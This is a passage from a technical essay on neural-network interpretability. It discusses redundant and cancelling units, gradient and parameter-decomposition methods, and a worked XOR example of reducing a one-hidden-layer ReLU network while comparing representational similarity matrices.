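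Another defence of studying activations is that they help people understand what a model represents. Knowing that a model distinguishes red from blue is useful even if the method divides concepts differently from the model. One commenter added that weights alone can't show whether a classifier is safe, since that depends on what its categories mean. These are good reasons to keep studying activations, but the model may still not use a feature that is meaningful to people.

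*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether three activation-based tools helped AI agents predict how language models would behave. None improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. The tools sometimes revealed useful information, but in other cases they misled the agents or missed what mattered. The same kinds of tools clearly helped in auditing games with narrowly fine-tuned models. The study didn't isolate redundant features, so these may not be why the tools failed.

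### Using gradients and weights

Gradients measure how the output would respond to a small change in each unit's activity. For the three-unit XOR network, the gradient is always (2, −1, 0), which correctly identifies the idle unit. For the two cancelling copies it is (5, −5), so the gradient alone makes both look important. But their activities are always equal, so they never vary along (1, −1), the direction in which a change would affect the output. Telling redundant features from used ones therefore requires both the activations and the gradients.

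Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues follow this approach in their 2024 paper on degeneracy in the loss landscape. They propose describing a layer in coordinates that leave out directions in which either the activations or the gradients vanish.

Gradients with respect to the weights distinguish redundant features from used ones less clearly. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which finds directions in weight space by reconstructing these gradients for individual inputs. The idle XOR unit's readout weight is zero, so changing its two incoming weights or its bias doesn't affect the output, but changing the readout weight does. A gradient-based method could therefore still detect the unit.

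Parameter decomposition instead tries to divide the weights into mechanisms. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts. For each input, as few parts as possible should be necessary, and removing any combination of the others should barely change the output. During training, an adversary searches for the full or partial removals that change the output most.

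This requirement addresses the problem with single-unit ablation. If the incoming weights of two cancelling copies were in separate parts, the adversary could change the output by removing just one of those parts. If a single part contains both sets of incoming weights, removing any fraction of it changes both activities equally, so they still cancel. The method can then treat that part as unnecessary for every input.

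Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They compared it with transcoders, which approximate what a layer computes using a sparse set of simple functions. Under standard training, their method achieved a better balance between accuracy and the number of active parts. It was also less sensitive than end-to-end methods to differences between training and testing conditions. They then used the decomposition to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. This is promising evidence that the parts matter to the computation, although the model is tiny by current standards.

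*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces computation by recovering only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs. This wouldn't show that the remaining weights are redundant, since the network might use them on other inputs.

### Checking a one-hidden-layer network

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the test for symmetry-equivalence suggests a more direct procedure:

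1. Sort the units into classes by where they bend, and set constant units aside.
2. Compute each class's summed rescaled readout (readout weight times the length of the incoming weights and bias). A sum of zero marks a non-essential class.
3. Compute the leftover from the linear parts, any constant units and the output bias.
4. Remove units from non-essential classes if their linear parts cancel or add up to a constant that the output bias can absorb. Otherwise, keep units that can supply the missing line.
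5. In essential classes, merge units that are active on the same side of their boundary.
6. Check that the output hasn't changed, including at inputs outside the dataset, and compare the representational similarity matrices (RSMs) before and after.

Merging leaves the scale of each new unit undetermined, so the comparison also needs a rule for setting it, such as minimum-norm selection.

For the XOR network with one idle unit, the first three steps give:

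| Unit | Length | Readout weight | Rescaled readout | Linear part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(u) | 1 | 2 | 2 | u |
| ReLU(u + √2) | √3 | −1 | −√3 | −(u + √2)/2 |
| ReLU(v + √2) | √3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the output bias of 1/√2, the leftover is u/2. The idle unit contributes nothing to the leftover and has a rescaled readout of zero, so we can delete it. The other two units belong to different essential classes, so we must keep both. The RSM's off-diagonal entries change from 0, 4, 2, 2, 4, 8 to 0, 4, 2, 0, 0, 4.

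The three-unit network's RSM has a correlation of only 0.695 with the RSM of its reduced version, although the two networks compute the same function. It has exactly the same correlation with the RSM of the reference network from the other XOR family, which computes a different function.

The leftover matters because units whose rescaled readouts cancel may still contribute a line that is necessary to compute the function, as in the two-unit network for f(x) = x.

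### Approximate copies

Trained units rarely have exactly equal weights, so a practical version of this procedure has to decide which units are close enough to group. That decision has to take into account the readout weights as well as the distance between units, because small differences matter when the readout weights are large, as with the near-copies tanh(1.01x) and tanh(0.99x).

The summed readouts are also rarely exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose how large a change in the function to accept. A unit with a tiny readout weight may barely affect the output but contribute a lot to the RSM. Whether it counts as redundant depends on the error the analyst accepts, and the answer may differ for inputs far from the data.

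When Theiss and colleagues grouped their trained XOR networks into types, they stopped merging groups at the largest gap in the distances between them. A wide layer trained on real data may have no such gap separating copies from units that are merely similar. Expand-and-Cluster gets extra evidence by checking which units recur across several networks trained to compute the same function, but researchers have to train these new networks for each network they want to examine.
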